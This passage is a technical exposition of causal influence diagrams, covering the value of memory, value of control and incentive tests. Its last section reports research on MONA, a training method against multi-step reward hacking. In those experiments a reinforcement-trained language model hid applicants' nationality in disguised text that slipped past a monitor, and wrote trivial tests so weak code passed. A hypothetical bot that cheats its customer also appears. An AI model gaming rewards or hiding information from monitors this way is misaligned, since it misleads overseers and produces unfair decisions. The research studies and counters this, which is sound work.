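In the first two rows, the agent uses D1 to pass on the bit at the coin's position. In the second row, the copy is wrong 1% of the time. When it is wrong, the reported bit is right only half the time, so the agent expects 10 × (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 9.95 points for the bit. The best it can do is 10.99 with the link and 10.95 without it, so seeing the coin at D2 is worth 0.04.

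The value is small because the coin helps only when the copy is wrong. The value also depends on the weight of 10. If a correct bit earned only one point, the agent would do better to follow the copy even when it could see that the copy was wrong, so the link would be worth nothing.

The second diagram adds two decisions that relay the copy to the payoff. The agent is meant to copy B at the first relay and repeat that choice at the second, so that the payoff compares the reported position with the relayed value. But the agent also sees the coin at the relays, and it sees both relay choices at D2, so it can ignore the noisy copy and encode the coin in its own choices. In Carey and colleagues' policy, it always chooses 0 at the first relay and the coin's value at the second. At D2 it takes the exclusive-or of the two choices, which equals the coin. It reports the right position and the right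 bit, and the position also matches the relayed value, so it gets the full 11 without the link. No policy can get more than 11, so the link has no value in this model.

(The formulas for this model are in Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, a doctoral thesis that includes the paper as a chapter. The payoff printed there compares the position with the first relay, which this policy always sets to 0. The policy gets 11 only if the payoff uses the second relay, which also fits the description in the text.)

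Adding noise to a chance variable worked in the first diagram, but it doesn't help here because the agent chooses its decisions without error. Making the relays smaller doesn't help either, because a relay that can hold a copy of the coin can also hold the coin itself. Carey and colleagues call this the *superimposition problem* and conclude that solving it will take new insights.

The link may still have value in the second diagram. The encoding policy rules out only one model as a proof of this, and in a different model, using the relays in this way might lower the agent's utility.

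### What a complete answer would need

In their 2024 paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Carey and colleagues leave open whether Lee and Bareinboim's criterion is complete. The unresolved cases are diagrams in which the criterion can't remove a link and no theorem guarantees that the link can be valuable. They note that nobody had proved a criterion complete for links from earlier decisions, even for soluble diagrams.

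A proof of completeness would have to supply a model for every link that the criterion can't remove. Carey and colleagues prove part of what this requires. Suppose every decision leads to utility, every link is requisite, and one tries to give up a single observation without using hidden background variables. If the payoff, observation and ordering conditions can't all be met, then there is an information path from the observation and a control path from one of the decisions at which the agent would give it up. Both paths end at the same variable, either U or another observation.

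In their argument, each condition requires certain variables to come before others. If these requirements are compatible, they give an order that meets the conditions. Otherwise they form a cycle, which gives the paths. When the paths end at another observation, one applies the result again from there, until a pair of paths reaches U. The missing step is to turn these paths into a model that the agent can't defeat by encoding the answer elsewhere.

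The fix condition needs separate treatment. The note example shows that an observation can be valuable when only this condition fails, and the model for that example is easy to find by hand. A full proof would need a construction that works for every such diagram.

To show instead that the criterion is incomplete, one would need a diagram with a link that is worthless in every model, even though no choice of sets and order satisfies the criterion. Checking the choices is slow but finite. Proving that the link is worthless is harder because the argument must cover all possible probabilities and payoffs, as Lee and Bareinboim's proof does by replacing averages with maxima. Carey and colleagues suggest that diagrams like the one with the relays could be a starting point. The encoding policy would then have to be extended into a general method that always lets the agent do without the link, whatever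 else the payoff requires of its choices at the relays.

For a diagram that falls into this gap, one can still search for a model directly by choosing small sets of values, trying different probabilities and payoffs, and comparing the best deterministic policies with and without the link. If the best policy with the link does better in even one model, the observation can be valuable. If the search finds no such model, the question remains open, because the constructions above sometimes need long strings, unequal payoffs or a small amount of noise, which the search may miss.

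## Comparing the verdicts with and without memory, and measuring the difference

One can measure the value of an agent's memory by analysing the same diagram with and without the memory link. The value is the difference between the best expected utilities in the two versions. Removing the link may also change the value of other observations, and an observation that is worthless with memory may become valuable without it.

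### The note example with an unreliable note

Suppose the note B differs from what the agent wrote with probability e, between 0 and 0.5, and the agent can't tell when it does. The note is exact at e = 0 and pure noise at e = 0.5.

If the agent has only the note at D2, it does best to write down the coin and copy the note, which gives an expected utility of 1 − e. If either A → D1 or B → D2 is removed, it can only get 0.5, so each of these observations is worth 0.5 − e. If the agent also remembers the coin, it gets 1 and needs neither observation. The memory link A → D2 is therefore worth 1 − (1 − e) = e.

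If the agent instead remembers what it chose at D1, it can use that choice as an error-free record of the coin. The note becomes worthless, and seeing the coin at D1 is worth 0.5.

| What the agent remembers at D2 | Best expected utility | Value of seeing the coin at D1 | Value of reading the note at D2 | Value of the memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 − e | 0.5 − e | 0.5 − e | – |
| its choice at D1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | e |
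| the coin | 1 | 0 | 0 | e |
| the coin and its choice | 1 | 0 | 0 | e for both together, 0 for either given the other |

For three values of e, the comparison between remembering nothing and remembering the coin gives these numbers:

| e | Best expected utility without memory | Value of the coin at D1, and of the note at D2, without memory | Value of remembering the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
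| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last two columns always add up to 0.5, which is what an agent with no information at D2 would gain by learning how the coin landed. The note contributes 0.5 − e of this gain, and memory contributes the remaining e.

Some of the zeros hold for every model of the graph, and others only for this one. When the agent remembers the coin, the reduction deletes both A → D1 and B → D2, so both links are worthless whatever the probabilities and payoffs. When it remembers only its choice, the reduction deletes B → D2, leaving essentially the diagram that Carey and colleagues use to show that a remembered choice can be valuable. But the zeros for memory at e = 0 and for the note at e = 0.5 depend on how reliable the note is, which the graph doesn't specify.

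### What forgetting changes

When the agent forgets the coin, an earlier observation and a written note become valuable, as long as the note is better than noise. If the note is also imperfect, the memory of a past choice becomes valuable too. An observation that is worthless to an agent with full memory therefore needs to be tested again if the agent loses some of that memory.

The agent's earlier behaviour may also have to change. If it remembers the coin, every rule at D1 is optimal, including always writing heads, but if it forgets the coin and e is below 0.5, the only optimal deterministic rules are copying and reversing. Removing a link into D2 has changed which rules are optimal at D1, although the agent sees the same thing and has the same options at D1.

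An accurate record can make memory worthless, as the exact note does. The reduction keeps A → D2, so it doesn't show that the memory is unnecessary, and anyone relying on this has to check the record itself. If the record is wrong even 10% of the time, remembering the coin is worth 0.1.

Forgetting that leaves the diagram soluble doesn't make the best later rule depend on earlier rules, but it can still lower the agent's best expected utility. Suppose the agent never reads the note, so the link B → D2 is missing from both versions. The diagram is then soluble with or without the memory, but forgetting the coin lowers the best expected utility from 1 to 0.5. Nothing the agent does at D1 can help it at D2, so seeing the coin at D1 has no value in either version. Measuring the loss from forgetting therefore requires comparing the best expected utilities, even when both diagrams are soluble.

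### Solving both versions

In larger problems, the comparison requires software that finds the best policy for each version. Terho, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) present an exact method that works with or without perfect recall. It builds on Decision Programming, an earlier framework that turns the diagram into a mixed-integer linear program, which is an optimisation problem with linear formulas and some variables that must be whole numbers. Each combination of something the agent might see and an option it then has gets a variable, which is 1 if the agent takes that option and 0 otherwise. Other variables mark which courses of events are possible under the resulting policy. The program multiplies the probability of each possible course by its utility and maximises the sum.

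The forgetting version of the note example needs eight 0–1 variables, four for each decision. Adding A → D2 doubles the number for D2 to eight, which brings the total to 12.

The choice of solver can distort the comparison. Terho and colleagues point out that the default algorithm in GeNIe, a program for solving influence diagrams, assumes perfect recall. The default algorithm in another program, Hugin, stops when no change to a single decision rule would improve the policy, so it can miss the best policy when memory is limited. In the note example with e = 0.1, remembering the coin is worth 0.1. A solver that assumes perfect recall gives 1 for both versions, so the memory appears worth 0. A solver that stops at "always write heads, always guess heads" gives 0.5 for the forgetting version, so the memory appears worth 0.5.

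A search of this kind can make memory look harmful. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) gives a single-agent example. If the agent forgets, the only policy that no single change improves is the best one, with a utility of 1. If it remembers, a second policy also meets that condition, with a utility close to 0. The best policy still gives 1, but the search may not find it.

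### Recall in decision trees

Game theorists usually study memory with trees instead of influence diagrams. Each path from the root to a leaf is one complete course of events, and each leaf has a payoff. An *information set* is a group of decision points that the agent can't tell apart, so the agent has to follow the same rule at all of them.

In the example with an unreliable note, the agent may face its second decision at any of eight points, one for each combination of coin, choice and note. If it has only the note, these points form two information sets of four. If it also remembers the coin, they form four sets of two, and if it remembers its choice as well, each point is its own set.

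An agent has *perfect recall* if any two points in the same information set have the same history of the agent's earlier information sets and choices, and *imperfect recall* otherwise. The agent has imperfect recall even in the remembering version, because it forgets what it chose to write.

The agent loses nothing by forgetting its own choice, since it can work out that choice from the coin and its rule. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) distinguishes forgetting one's own action from forgetting a signal. In the forgetting version, the agent also forgets the coin, which is a signal.

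*Absentmindedness* is a more severe form of imperfect recall in which the agent may pass through the same information set more than once on a single path. It can't occur in an influence diagram. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) defines the degree of absentmindedness as the largest number of points on one path that belong to the same set. In an example from Berker and colleagues' 2024 paper, an agent, Lenny, has to choose left n/2 times and then right n/2 times, and his memory is reset before every choice. He would be certain to succeed with perfect recall, but without it he can do no better than choose at random each time, which gives him a 1/2ⁿ probability of success, or 1 in 16 for four choices.

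### The value of recall

Berker and colleagues define the *value of recall* as a ratio:

value of recall = best expected utility with perfect recall / best expected utility without it.

The value of recall is the agent's payoff with perfect recall divided by its payoff in the original problem, where payoffs must be non-negative. Restoring perfect recall means splitting the information sets only as far as necessary, so that the agent remembers what it once knew but learns nothing new. In one example, the agent gets 2/3 in the original problem, 3/2 with perfect recall and 2 with perfect information, so the value of recall is 9/4. Using perfect information instead would give a ratio of 3, but this would include the benefit of learning the outcome of a chance event that the agent had never observed.

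In the note example, the value of recall is 1/(1 − e). It is 1 when the note is exact (e = 0), about 1.11 when e is 0.1, and 2 when the note is noise (e = 0.5). The corresponding differences are 0, 0.1 and 0.5.

Unlike the difference, the ratio stays the same if we multiply every payoff by a positive number. But it changes if we add 1 to every payoff, which doesn't affect the difference. With a useless note, for instance, the ratio falls from 1/0.5 = 2 to 2/1.5, or about 1.33. The ratio is therefore only meaningful if the payoffs have a natural zero.

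Berker and colleagues show that the value of recall is 1 for a single agent who is not absentminded in a problem without chance events, because the agent can plan every choice in advance. With chance events, the ratio can be arbitrarily large. In another of their examples, chance picks one of n equally likely outcomes, and an agent called Dory has to name it twice. She sees the outcome the first time but has forgotten it by the second, and she gets 1 only if both answers are right. Her best expected utility is 1/n, compared with 1 if she remembers, so the value of recall is n.

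With several players, more memory can hurt, so the ratio can fall below 1. Berker and colleagues describe an investment bot, Bobble, that may cheat its customer, Alice, either during a free trial or after she has handed over her money. If Bobble can't tell which stage it is in, cheating risks exposure during the trial, so it does best to be honest throughout. Alice trusts it, and Bobble gets a payoff of 2. If Bobble can remember that the trial is over, it would do best to cheat afterwards. Alice anticipates this and leaves, so Bobble gets 0.

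### The largest gain over all payoffs

The 2024 definition takes the payoffs as given. Berker and colleagues (2026) keep the tree and the chance probabilities fixed but take the largest ratio over all non-negative payoffs. They show how to calculate this maximum for any added information, whether or not the agent once knew it, as long as the agent is not absentminded.

They illustrate the calculation with a buyer who is offered a used car at a fixed price. The car is equally likely to be good or a lemon, and the buyer can't tell which. With an inspection, the buyer can buy a good car and decline a lemon. Without one, no plan allows both outcomes, because they require different choices at the same information set. If each of these outcomes pays 1 and everything else pays 0, the inspection raises the expected payoff from 0.5 to 1, a ratio of 2. Other payoffs can't give a larger ratio, because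 the uninformed buyer can aim for whichever outcome contributes more to the informed buyer's expected payoff. The ratio measures the value of perfect information rather than recall, because the buyer never knew the car's quality.

The probabilities don't affect the largest ratio as long as they are positive. Suppose nine cars in ten are good, buying a good car pays 1, and declining a lemon pays 9. Each of these outcomes contributes 0.9 to the informed buyer's expected payoff, for a total of 1.8. The uninformed buyer must make the same choice for every car and so gets only 0.9, which makes the ratio 2 again.

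The general case uses a *conflict graph*, drawn for a fixed deterministic policy of the better-informed agent. Its vertices are the leaves that the policy can reach. An edge joins two leaves if reaching them requires different choices at the same information set of the original problem. The less-informed agent has a policy that can reach every leaf in a given set if and only if no edge joins two of them.

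Each leaf has a weight equal to its probability times its payoff. The better-informed agent collects the total weight, while the less-informed agent collects at most the weight of the heaviest conflict-free set. If the payoffs are scaled so that no conflict-free set weighs more than 1, the largest possible total weight is the *fractional chromatic number* of the graph. An ordinary colouring divides the vertices into conflict-free sets, one for each colour. A fractional colouring may use fractions of such sets, as long as the fractions covering each vertex add up to at least 1. Berker and colleagues prove that the largest ratio is the maximum of this number over the better-informed agent's deterministic policies.

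The used-car graph consists of two vertices joined by an edge, so its fractional chromatic number is 2. The number is less obvious for a cycle of five vertices. In the corresponding problem, one of five cases arranged in a circle is chosen at random. The agent sees which case it is in, forgets it, and then must pass two tests. Each test also appears in one of the neighbouring cases, where the correct answer is the opposite.

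With perfect recall, the agent can pass both tests in every case. Without it, the agent can't succeed in both of two neighbouring cases, so it succeeds in at most two of the five. If success has utility 1, failure has utility 0, and the cases are equally likely, the ratio of the best expected utility with perfect recall to the best without it is 1/(2/5) = 5/2.

Changing the payoffs for success can't increase this ratio. There are five pairs of cases that are not neighbours, and each case belongs to two of them. If the forgetful agent picked one of these pairs at random and followed a policy that succeeds in both cases, it would succeed in each case with probability 2/5. Its expected payoff would then be 2/5 of the remembering agent's, and its best deterministic policy does at least as well.

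The value of perfect information, by contrast, is always a whole number if the agent has perfect recall. Berker and colleagues show that the fractional chromatic number then equals the size of the largest group of leaves that all conflict with one another. The five-cycle can't occur in such a problem, because the forgetful agent in it repeatedly confuses histories that have already passed through different information sets, which an agent with perfect recall can't do.

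The exact result also improves on the 2024 paper's bound, which depends on how the tree branches at chance events. For the five-cycle, the older bound is 5 and the exact value is 5/2. For the note example, when the note is unreliable, the older bound is 4 and the exact value is 2.

### How hard the calculation is

Deciding whether the largest value of perfect information reaches a given threshold is NP-complete for an agent with perfect recall. If the answer is yes, a computer can quickly verify it given a suitable policy for the informed agent, but no known method finds such a policy quickly in general. The calculation is fast if the information sets are small.

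The corresponding problem for the value of recall is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a class that researchers believe is harder still. Proving that the value reaches the threshold requires payoffs and a policy for the remembering agent such that *every* policy of the forgetful agent does sufficiently worse. Even once these are given, checking all the forgetful agent's policies may take too long. Berker and colleagues note that the solvers that often work well on NP problems therefore cannot be applied here.

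The 2024 paper shows that computing the value of recall is NP-hard even for a single agent with known payoffs. Choosing which memories to restore is also NP-hard when information sets can be split only a limited number of times. Choosing the memories remains NP-hard even with a hypothetical device that instantly gives the best expected utility of any single-agent problem, because there may be too many combinations of memories to compare.

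### Whether there can be a gain, and how large it can be

The graphical tests and the largest value of recall answer different questions:

| | Graphical tests | Largest value of recall |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | the arrows | the tree, the information sets and the chance probabilities |
| What varies | the possible values, the probabilities and the payoffs | the non-negative payoffs |
| What the payoffs may depend on | the parents of the utility nodes | the whole course of events |
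| Result | whether any gain is possible | how large the gain can be, as a ratio |

The graph alone doesn't limit the ratio; a limit requires a fixed tree. If A is a fair die with n sides instead of a coin, and the note is blank, remembering A raises the best expected utility from 1/n to 1. The ratio is then n, which can be arbitrarily large.

The ratio, however, can exceed 1 for a link that is worthless in the diagram. In the remembering version, reading the note has no value in any model of the diagram. But the payoffs in a tree can depend on the note, so they could reward the agent for naming what it says. With such payoffs and a note that is wrong 10% of the time, reading it raises the best expected utility from 0.9 to 1. The diagram rules out these payoffs because it has no arrow from B to U.

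This freedom matters in the forgetting version, where the value of recall over all payoffs in the tree is 2 whatever e is, even if the note is exact. For example, suppose the agent gets 1 only if it writes heads *and* later guesses the coin correctly. If it used the note to record the coin, it would lose the payoff whenever the coin shows tails, so it gets 0.5 without memory and 1 with it.

If the payoffs depend only on the coin and the guess, as the diagram requires, the ratio can't exceed 1/(1 − e). The forgetful agent can write down the coin and then make the best guess given the note, which earns it at least a share 1 − e of what the remembering agent gets. The note's reliability therefore limits the gain from memory only if the payoffs don't penalize the agent for using the note.

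## Testing whether the agent gains from influencing a variable

An agent that has to rely on an inaccurate note would gain from a better memory, and also from a more accurate note. Gaining from setting a variable is different from gaining from observing one, but the arrows alone can rule out either kind of gain. Everitt and colleagues give complete tests for agents with a single decision. With several decisions, similar tests can still rule out gains, but an agent may gain nothing from influencing a variable even when the tests don't rule it out.

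### Control, influence and response

The *value of control* of a chance variable B is the gain in best expected utility if the agent could also set how B responds to its parents:

VoC(B) = max over π and g of E[U | π, g] − max over π of E[U | π],

where π is a policy and g is a rule that gives B a value for each combination of its parents' values. With control, B is in effect one more decision, which the agent makts knowing B's parents and nothing else. The value is never negative, because some rule g does at least as well as B's original probabilities, for the same reason that an agent never needs to randomise its own decisions.

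An agent can gain different amounts from seeing a variable and from setting it. In coin-matching, seeing the coin raises the best expected utility from 0.5 to 1, and an agent that sees it would gain nothing by also choosing how it lands. If U = A + D instead, with A and D each 0 or 1, seeing the coin adds nothing, but setting it to 1 raises the best expected utility from 1.5 to 2.

A variable can have value of control even if the agent has no way to influence it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would always value its opponent's immediate resignation, even if no move could bring it about. An *instrumental control incentive* exists only if the agent's own decision affects its utility through the variable.

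To state this precisely, we need a more detailed model, in which every chance variable is a fixed function of its parents and an independent random disturbance. An unreliable note's disturbance determines whether the note reverses what the agent writes. Holding the disturbances fixed lets us work out what the note would have read if the agent had written something else.

Write B_d for the value that B would have if the agent had chosen d. Write U(B_d) for the utility if B took that value while the agent's actual decision still had its usual effects along all other routes. There is an instrumental control incentive on B if, for every optimal policy, some option d and some possible observations c satisfy

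E[U(B_d) | c] ≠ E[U | c].

(The 2021 definition applies to one particular c and doesn't specify whether it means some d or every d. The 2020 version asks for some d.)

A *response incentive* concerns influence in the other direction, from a variable to the decision. Write D_a for the decision that the agent would make if an outside intervention set A to a, and ε for the values of all the disturbances. There is a response incentive on A if, for every optimal policy,

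D_a(ε) ≠ D(ε) for some a and some ε.

The agent need not see A itself, because a change in A can affect something the agent does see. Both definitions refer to every optimal policy because an agent that can do equally well without using a variable has no incentive to use it.

In the running example of the 2020 paper, a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online and wants students to do well in a test. The decision affects attendance, which affects the test results. Illness and the number of graduate students in the class also affect attendance, but the lecturer knows only the number of graduate students in advance. The lecturer would benefit from controlling all four variables, but has an instrumental control incentive only on attendance and the test results, because the decision doesn't affect the other two. The lecturer can have a response incentive on the number of graduate students,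 but not on illness, because the lecturer can't foresee it.

Carey adds *impact incentives*, which cover an agent's influence on a variable whether it serves the agent's utility or is only a side effect.

### The tests for a single decision

For a diagram with one decision D, each concept has its own test:

| Concept | It can occur if and only if there is |
|---|---|
| positive value of control of B | a directed path from B to a utility node in the reduced diagram |
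| instrumental control incentive on B | a directed path from D through B to a utility node |
| response incentive on A | a directed path from A to D in the reduced diagram |

The reduction matters for the value of control because a variable may lead to utility only through an observation that the agent doesn't need. For the agent that sees both a coin and a clerk's copy of it, the original diagram has a path from the copy through the decision to utility. The reduction deletes the link from the copy to the decision, since the agent can ignore the copy and so can't gain from a better one. The test for instrumental control incentives can use the original diagram, because a directed path that leaves the only decision can't return to it through an information link.

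*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* proves the test for instrumental control incentives in a few lines. If D can't affect B, then B_d equals B. If B can't affect utility, replacing B with B_d doesn't change the utility. For the converse, suppose there is a directed path from D through B to U. Let D be 0 or 1, let every variable on the path copy the one before it, and let everything else be constant. The agent then chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1, but if B had the value it would have after the choice 0, the utility would be 0.

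A decision is *counterfactually fair* with respect to an attribute such as race if, given what is known about the person, a different value of the attribute would not have changed the decision. The same paper proves that some optimal policy is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute if and only if there is no response incentive on that attribute.

It illustrates this with a hypothetical program that predicts car accidents from a driver's address and marital status. Age affects the true accident rate, but none of the program's inputs depend on age, so there is no response incentive on age. Marital status is an input but is unrelated to accidents, so the reduction deletes the link from marital status to the prediction. Race affects where people live, and the address helps to predict recorded accidents. A directed path therefore leads from race through the address to the prediction,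 even though race is not an input and adding it to the address would not improve the prediction.

In another example, a social media company rewards an algorithm for the clicks its posts attract. The posts affect users' opinions, which affect the clicks, so the algorithm can have an incentive to change people's opinions. The proposed remedy is to reward it for the clicks predicted from users' original opinions. The posts still affect opinions, but the resulting opinions no longer affect the reward. The remedy fails if the predictions include the effect of changed opinions. The paper also warns that removing an incentive on one variable may achieve little if an incentive on a closely related variable leads to the same decisions.

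A variable's timing helps to explain which concepts apply to it. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* compares a state S1, which the agent can take into account before it acts, with a state S2 and reward R2 that come afterwards. S1 has value of information, value of control and a response incentive, but the agent can't influence it. S2 and R2, which the agent can influence but can't respond to, have value of control and an instrumental control incentive.

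### Why the arrows must be causal

The tests for influence need arrows that show what would happen if someone intervened, whereas in the tests for observation an arrow can often point either way, as long as the diagram gives the right probabilities under every policy.

Suppose an agent decides whether to switch on a heater, D. The heater changes the room temperature T, an exact thermometer shows the reading R, and the agent's utility U depends on the temperature. The causal diagram has the arrows D → T, T → R and T → U. A second diagram, with the arrows D → R, R → T and T → U, gives the same probabilities for each choice because the reading always equals the temperature. But in the second diagram the reading lies on a directed path from the decision to utility, so the tests allow a positive value of control and an instrumental control incentive on the reading. The tests rule out both on the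 causal diagram, where no arrow leaves R because forcing the thermometer to show 21 degrees doesn't warm the room.

The test for response incentives can fail in the same way. If the agent now reads the thermometer before it decides, and its payoff (U) depends on the current temperature (T) and its decision (D), the causal arrows are T → R, R → D, T → U and D → U, where R is the reading. Replacing only T → R with R → T gives a diagram that, with suitable probabilities, describes exactly the same observations and payoffs, even if the thermometer is inaccurate. Both diagrams also give the same result for whether reading the thermometer can be valuable. But the reversed diagram has no directed path from T to D, so the test wrongly rules out a response incentive on the temperature.

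Everitt and colleagues make this point with paired diagrams, and the 2020 paper mentions an argument by Miller, Milli and Hardt that nobody can infer incentives without causal assumptions. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, limits the claim to some incentives, which fits the two thermometer examples. We can establish the value of reading the thermometer without knowing which way the arrow points, but we need to know the direction to establish the value of controlling the thermometer.

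### Ruling out gains with several decisions

Van Merwijk and colleagues left the value of control and the related incentives to future work. Carey's thesis includes a section on incentives in settings with several decisions, but it claims completeness for its incentive tests only in settings with a single decision. The results below are inferences from the published results on observations, not theorems quoted from a paper.

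Let B be a chance variable with no directed path to a utility node in the reduced diagram. Take any rule g for setting B, and let M_g be the model in which g replaces B's own probabilities. Since g uses only B's parents, M_g is another model of the same graph. It follows that

V(M_g) = V(M_g reduced) = V(M reduced) = V(M),

where "reduced" means without the non-requisite links. The first and last steps hold because deleting these links preserves the best expected utility in every model of the graph, including M_g. The middle step holds because B no longer leads to utility, so under any policy that uses only the remaining links, the agent gets the same expected utility however B behaves. Controlling B is therefore worth nothing, in a soluble or an insoluble diagram.

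The same reasoning applies to the two incentives if "optimal policy" now means a set of rules that is best for all decisions together. The agent always has an optimal policy that uses only the links in the reduced diagram. If that diagram has no directed path from D through B to utility, then under this policy either D can't affect B or B can't affect utility, so there is no instrumental control incentive on B. If it has no directed path from A to D, then D doesn't respond to A under this policy, so there is no response incentive on A.

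Before looking for directed paths, one can also delete the links that Lee and Bareinboim's criterion shows to be worthless. These deletions preserve the best expected utility in every model, and they can make the tests stronger.

Some positive results also carry over from the single-decision case. If a directed path leads from D through B to a utility node without passing through any other decision, the graph allows an instrumental control incentive on B. The copying model from the single-decision proof still works, because the agent's other decisions have no effect in it. Similarly, if B has a directed path to utility with no decision on it, we can set B to 0 by default and make the payoff equal to B, so that control over B is worth 1.

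If every such path passes through another decision, the verdict can be wrong, as in the earlier example where Lee and Bareinboim's criterion shows that the agent can give up observing both the signal S and the note B. The reduction alone keeps the path D1 → B → D2 → U, but once the agent gives up both observations, the note has no path to utility, so controlling it is worthless in every model.

This kind of counterexample doesn't arise in soluble diagrams, because every link from a chance variable that remains after the reduction can be valuable. But the theorem that proves this provides a model in which the agent gains from *seeing* a variable, and the agent may gain nothing from *setting* a variable that it needs to see, as in coin-matching. A path may also run through a link from an earlier decision, which can remain after the reduction without having value in any model. A complete test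 for the value of control would need new models that handle both difficulties.

### Controlling the note and the coin

In the note example, suppose the note is wrong with probability e, where e is at most 0.5. In the forgetting version, the agent writes down the result of the coin flip, later copies the note, and gets 1 − e on average. If it could also set how the note depends on what it writes, it would make the note always correct and get 1, so controlling the note is worth e.

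In the remembering version, the original diagram also has the path D1 → B → D2 → U. But the reduction deletes B → D2, so the note no longer leads to utility, and controlling it is worth 0 in every model of the graph. The same is true if the agent remembers its choice at D1 instead of the coin, because the reduction deletes B → D2 in that case too.

Controlling the coin is worth e in the forgetting version, because the agent could set it to heads and always guess heads. In the remembering version, control is worth 0 only because the agent already gets the maximum payoff. The arrow A → U remains in the reduced diagram, and control would be valuable if the payoff included an extra reward for heads.

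The agent's instrumental control incentive on the note differs from the value of controlling the note. In the forgetting version, suppose the agent copies the coin at D1 and the note at D2. If the note were changed to what it would have been had the agent written the wrong side, the expected utility would fall from 1 − e to e. With an exact note, it would fall from 1 to 0, although control over the note is worth nothing because the agent already determines its content. With a note that is pure noise, control is worth 0.5, but the agent has no instrumental control incentive because its choice at D1 doesn't affect the expected utility.

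When e is below 0.5, the forgetting version also has a response incentive on the coin at both decisions. At D2 the agent doesn't see the coin, but under every optimal policy a change in the coin changes the writing, the note and then the guess. If the agent remembers the coin, the response incentive at D1 disappears, since always writing heads is also optimal.

### Fixed later rules or a joint plan

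These results assume that the agent chooses its rules at D1 and D2 together. One can also study D1 alone by holding the rule at D2 fixed. D2 then becomes a chance variable with probabilities given by that rule, and the single-decision tests apply to D1 unchanged.

The two approaches can give different answers for the same model:

| Version | Rule at D2 | Best expected utility | Value of controlling the note | Incentive on the note at D1, for e below 0.5 |
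|---|---|---|---|---|
| forgetting | best joint plan | 1 − e | e | yes |
| forgetting | always heads | 0.5 | 0 | no |
| remembering | best joint plan | 1 | 0 | no |
| remembering | copy the note | 1 − e | e | yes |

In the last row, the agent remembers the coin but follows a rule that doesn't use this memory. Given that rule, its best choice at D1 is to write an accurate note. So a fixed rule can create an incentive that is absent from every sensible joint plan. It can also remove an incentive, as the second row shows.

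The joint analysis is right when a planner chooses the whole policy in advance. The later rules should stay fixed if a separate process determines them, or if someone trains one decision while leaving the others unchanged. A graphical test with fixed later rules covers every possible rule, including bad ones, so it should use the original links into those decisions, because deleting a link that a fixed rule uses would change the problem.

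With a joint plan, a path through a later decision matters only if the information it carries is useful for that decision. This is relevant to intention because Carey describes models in which an agent intends to influence a variable if that influence is the reason its policy is optimal. Suppose the note's only route to utility is through D2. If observing the note is not material at D2, the agent has an optimal policy that ignores it, so influencing D2 through the note can't be what makes every optimal policy good. If the single route is longer, the input that each later decision receives along it must be material.

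The condition is too strict if there are several routes. Suppose the agent sees a fair six-sided die at D1 and writes an exact note. It reads the note at two later decisions, D2 and D3, without remembering anything else, and gets 1 if at least one of its guesses there is right. Reading the note at either decision is enough to get 1, so neither observation is material by itself. Without either observation, its best expected utility falls from 1 to 1/3, so the agent gains from influencing the note. We therefore have to check whether the agent can give up all the routes together, not only whether it can give up each one.

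### Training each action on its own reward

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of analysis to support a method of training AI systems that is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high reward through a sequence of actions that its designers would not want. For example, the system might use an early action to make a later evaluation easier to pass.

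Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action to increase the current reward and the expected later rewards. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, instead chooses an action a in state s to maximise

r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the action's actual consequences. The system can still learn actions that pay off later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they would be useful.

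Their Theorem 3.1 compares the incentives at one action a_i under MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning. Under MONA, the system has an instrumental control incentive on the next state in the diagram, s_i, and on the two rewards for the action, but not on later states or rewards. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it has one on every state and reward from s_i to the end.

The proof applies the single-decision test to the diagram for a_i. It doesn't discuss the rules for later actions, which the test requires one to hold fixed. In this case, the treatment of later actions doesn't change the graphical verdict. For ordinary reinforcement learning, the proof uses the paths

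a_i → s_i → s_{i+1} → … → s_j → r_j,

which pass through no later action. Under MONA, later rewards don't count as utility for a_i, and the later states don't lead back to the rewards that do, whatever the system does afterwards. The theorem still allows an incentive to manipulate the approval itself, for instance by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well.

One of the experiments closely resembles the forgetting version of the note example. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first rewrites a synthetic loan application without the applicant's nationality. It then accepts or rejects the application based only on the rewritten text. In the data, the correct decision matches the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time, so nationality corresponds to the coin and the rewritten text to the note.

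The researchers ran each method with five random seeds and gave both the same rewards, including a penalty for mentioning nationality in the text. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to put nationality into the text in a disguised form and scored higher than it could have without that information. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it described the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English instead of Welsh. With MONA, the model reached roughly the best score possible without nationality. The monitor detected little in either case, with penalties below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

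Holding the later rule fixed isn't enough, as a further test shows. The researchers froze a model that made the loan decisions and used its results to reward the rewritten text, while still training the rewriting step on its own reward. The disguised information came back, this time in the sentiment of the text. The frozen model already responded to that sentiment, so the path from the text through the decision to the reward remained. MONA removes this path only if the approval doesn't depend on what happens next.

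The researchers also trained the rewriting step with ordinary reinforcement learning and checked the results with a frozen decision-maker. Early in training, the model found a disguise that needed little coordination between the two steps. Later it found a better one that depended on both. In the note example, this corresponds to first learning to write for a given rule at D2 and then improving the two rules together.

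In a second experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote very simple tests, so poor code could easily get a high reward. With MONA, the model got a lower measured reward but did better on separate, more thorough tests. The comparison used ten random seeds per method.

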